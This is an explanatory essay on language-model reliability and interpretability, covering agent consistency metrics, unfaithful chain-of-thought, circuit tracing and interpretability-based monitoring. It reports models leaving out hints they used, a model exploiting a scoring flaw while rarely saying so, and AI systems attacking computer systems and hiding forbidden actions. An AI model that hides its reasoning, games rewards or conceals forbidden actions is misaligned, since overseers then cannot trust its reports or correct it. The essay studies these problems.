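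He rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, using code that Thinking Machines had done little to speed up. This source of instability is therefore largely a trade-off that companies make for speed. Removing it would help engineers reproduce faults but would not correct wrong answers.

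### Asking for the same recommendation three times

In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) measured how much chatbots' shopping advice varies. They submitted 117 requests for product recommendations, all written by real users, three times each to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI-written summary called an AI Overview. They used the consumer versions without logging in, so the chatbots had no earlier conversations to draw on.

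They compared the products named in each pair of answers, using the same measure of overlap as the studies of film lists. The average overlap was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. If each answer listed five products, two answers from ChatGPT would share about one or two products, two from Gemini about two, and two from AI Overviews about three. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed about as much as an answer from ChatGPT and one from AI Overviews.

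The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Some of the variation may also come from the web searches these systems run rather than from the model. Repeated requests were usually about two hours apart, and the sources shown with ChatGPT's answers also changed a great deal between requests. Shoppers get different advice whatever the cause, but an engineer trying to fix the problem would need to know whether to change the search or the model.

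ChatGPT was the least consistent of the three, but it worded its recommendations the most firmly. Of its answers that recommended a product, 73 percent called one the best, and 79 percent expressed a preference in the first person, with phrases such as "my pick". The first-person figure was 7 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for AI Overviews. Someone who asks ChatGPT only once sees a firm recommendation and has no reason to suspect that asking again might produce a different one.

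### Measuring the reliability of agents

Varying answers matter more when the model acts on them. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's booking system, that let it carry out a task in several steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, agents handle simulated customers' requests for refunds and changes to flight bookings.

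They divided reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs give the same result.
- Robustness: whether the agent copes with rewording, changed data formats and failing tools.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

To measure consistency, they ran every task five times. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a given task, its outcome consistency is

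C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, and 0 if it solves it half the time. Two agents that are each right 80 percent of the time can therefore get very different scores:

| | Always solves the same 80% of tasks | Solves every task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
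| Tasks solved in all five runs | 80% | 33% |

A company could use the first agent fairly safely by keeping it away from the tasks it fails. It couldn't do this with the second, which might fail any task. Two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and consistency is 1 minus twice that probability, so a score of 0.36 means that two runs disagree 32 percent of the time.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of p and make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with an 80 percent chance of solving each task would score 0.49 on average with five runs, because it would solve about a third of the tasks in all five by chance.

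Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run, but in a different order. The amount of computation they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to predict.

### Rewording, confidence and model size

To test robustness to rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had another language model reword each task five times without changing its meaning, then divided the agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. Like other comparisons of averages, this ratio can stay the same while individual results change. The researchers also made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. Most agents handled these technical problems well but differed considerably in how well they handled rewording. The latest models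 generally did a little better.

In the predictability tests, each agent reported how confident it was after finishing a task. Calibration, the match between that confidence and actual success, has improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did especially well. But an agent that solves 80 percent of its tasks can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 80 percent confidence every time, which would not help a user decide which tasks to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, how often an agent was more confident about a task it had solved than about one it had failed. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

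Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the lower consistency to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. The formula for consistency may be another reason. Suppose a small model always solves four of ten tasks and always fails the other six, while a large one always solves the same four and solves the other six half the time. The large model does at least as well on every task, and its accuracy is 70 percent, compared with 40 percent for the small model. But the large model's consistency is 0.4, while the small model's is 1. As with error-incoherence, a score can get worse because a model has improved, so anyone comparing models should look at consistency and accuracy together.

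The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA over the two years of releases, while accuracy rose much more.

That gap is worth taking seriously, but the researchers used only two benchmarks and ran each agent on only one set of supporting software. The τ-bench results cover just 26 tasks because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. An error in the answer key can make a rightly confident agent look overconfident. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, don't offer that setting. Those models may therefore have had a source of randomness that the older ones lacked, which complicates the comparison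 over time. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also no longer the most capable.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate measures of reliability are still needed because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and developers keep producing harder benchmarks as models improve. This is their reply to the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent that solves every task every time is perfectly consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence.

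The objection is stronger for any fixed set of tasks. An agent that solves each task 99 percent of the time has a consistency of 0.96, so on easy work the distinction between accuracy and consistency matters less as models improve. An airline using such an agent for 10,000 requests a day would still have 100 failures, and it could pass the risky requests to its staff only if the failures followed a pattern.

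How much reliability an agent needs also depends on whether someone reviews its work before it takes effect. A programmer who reviews an agent's code can discard a bad suggestion, but a mistaken refund that nobody reviews goes straight to the customer. Some tasks benefit from variety. Someone who asks for film night ideas, for example, would not want the same list every time.

### Reasons that leave out the real reason

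A user can ask a language model to explain a surprising answer, and reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Both kinds of text are easy to read and often sensible, but the model produces them the same way it produces any other text, so they need the same test of fidelity as heat maps or Shapley values.

Researchers can test whether a model reports what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint stated that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another put the answer in data attached to the question. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned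 the hint in 25 percent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Accounts that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Because a language model's answers vary, some would have changed without any hint, and Chen and colleagues corrected for this. If 40 answers in 100 switch to the hinted option, but ten would have switched to it by chance, only about 30 of the changes are due to the hint. Failing to mention the hint in the other ten should not count against the model.

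In another experiment, they trained a model in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned a high reward. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in less than 2 percent of cases.

These results show that written reasoning can omit a decisive influence, but a model can follow a hint without working anything out. It may need written steps more when the problem is hard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in its 2025 study *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, using clues so complicated that models could hardly exploit them without working through them in writing. In nearly every case where a model used such a clue, its written reasoning showed that it had. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the problem is hard than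 when it is easy.

That reassurance weakens as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning, because a problem that once required written reasoning may no longer require it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

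A correct answer can come with bad reasoning. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count this as a failure. They would count it as a success if a system detected that its reasoning was incomplete and passed the case to a person. This standard is strict for film recommendations but makes more sense for a system that advises technicians on repairs, because a technician who gets a good result from a bad argument may use the same argument on the next machine.

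An institution can check a language model's stated reason by changing the relevant input and comparing the answers. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and gives lack of experience as the reason. The employer can change the applicant's experience from two years to ten and run each version 20 times. If the model rejects the applicant 18 times with two years and 17 times with ten, experience was probably not the deciding factor. Running each version only once could mislead the employer, since the answer might change by chance.

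### How one model adds 36 and 59

Tests like this show which inputs matter, but not what happens between the input and the answer. Researchers who study the inside of a network usually look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 9. In circuit tracing, they use these features to build a substitute for parts of the network and map how the features affect one another for a single prompt. They then suppress some features in the original network to see whether its output changes as the map predicts.

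*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and worked out that the sum must end in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Both methods give 95, so checking the answer could not have shown which one the model used. The model probably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain how they add, and separately developed its own method during training. It could have written the explanation without any access to that method.

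Tracing can also show why a small change to a prompt alters the answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48 percent, about chance level. They found that features for detecting harm, and a feature associated with refusing requests, made the model draw less on the correct option when it chose its reply. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 percent.

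This last step provides strong evidence for the explanation, because suppressing the feature would not have corrected most of the wrong answers if it had merely accompanied them. But the finding concerns one kind of question and one model, and tracing often gives less clear results. The Anthropic researchers who studied the addition estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

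### The hope of a complete account

A trace explains a model's response to a single prompt. A more ambitious aim is to describe what each part of the network does on any input, as one can for a computer program. The weights are the natural place to look because they are the same for every prompt.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why a model's weights are hard to interpret. On a widely held view, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several unrelated features. Researchers call this superposition. They can try to separate the features, but these still interact through a limited number of shared channels. Two features that never occur together in real text can therefore have a strong connection in the weights. A reader of the weights would mistake this connection for part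 of the model's method, even though it is useless or even harmful. Turner and colleagues study these misleading connections in a model with a single layer, which suggests that the field is far from being able to interpret a large one.

Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, thinks the difficulty is exaggerated. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, which came from an early image network called InceptionV1. One of its neurons responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and seemed to combine unrelated things. Cammarata now believes the neuron was responding to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review report on the essay. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary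 improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data.

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and other researchers disagree about it. In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, a large model may remain opaque as a whole, both because of its size, like the linear model with 10,000 inputs, and because its parts interact.

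### Translating internal activity into words

Some newer methods try to identify what information a model is holding at a given moment, without tracing the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one called the Jacobian lens. It measures how strongly the activity at a middle layer affects the words the model may later produce, averages this over many passages of text, and uses the result to convert the activity into a list of words. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an accurate list from a middle layer might include "Texas", even if the model outputs only "Austin".

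The average includes some very noisy measurements, which can spoil the reading. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version sorts the activity into groups, mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. In what they describe as preliminary tests, it found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Two versions of the lens can therefore give different readings of the same activity, much as two attribution methods can give different reasons for the same prediction.

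Another approach describes a model's internal activity in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write these descriptions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it, and here the compressed form is the written description. The training doesn't require correct descriptions, which nobody has. Text that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain a good deal of information about the activity, but some of its statements may still be false.

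These tools are most useful when a model's output leaves something out. Anthropic reports that Claude has a kind of mental workspace whose contents do not appear in its output. In a hint experiment, a tool that could read such contents might show that the model had registered the professor's opinion, even if its written reasoning never mentioned it. Researchers would still have to suppress that information and see whether the answer changed, since a model can register a fact without using it.

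### Why Anthropic changed its aims

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand how neural networks produce their behaviour. Lindsey announced in December 2026 that the team had turned to work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving practical. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

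Lindsey also argues that people need to inspect models' internal activity directly, because as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people who read only the output will miss more problems. A second reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what information the model was using when it acted. They can find this out for one incident without understanding the whole network.

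A complete account may still be possible, and the longer project of finding one may look more attractive again if Cammarata's hypothesis holds up. For now, the most useful explanations of language models are partial ones. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors on its live systems on tools that translate internal activity, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Monitoring is easier than full explanation, because a monitor can usefully flag a suspicious case for a person to examine even if its description of the case is partly wrong.
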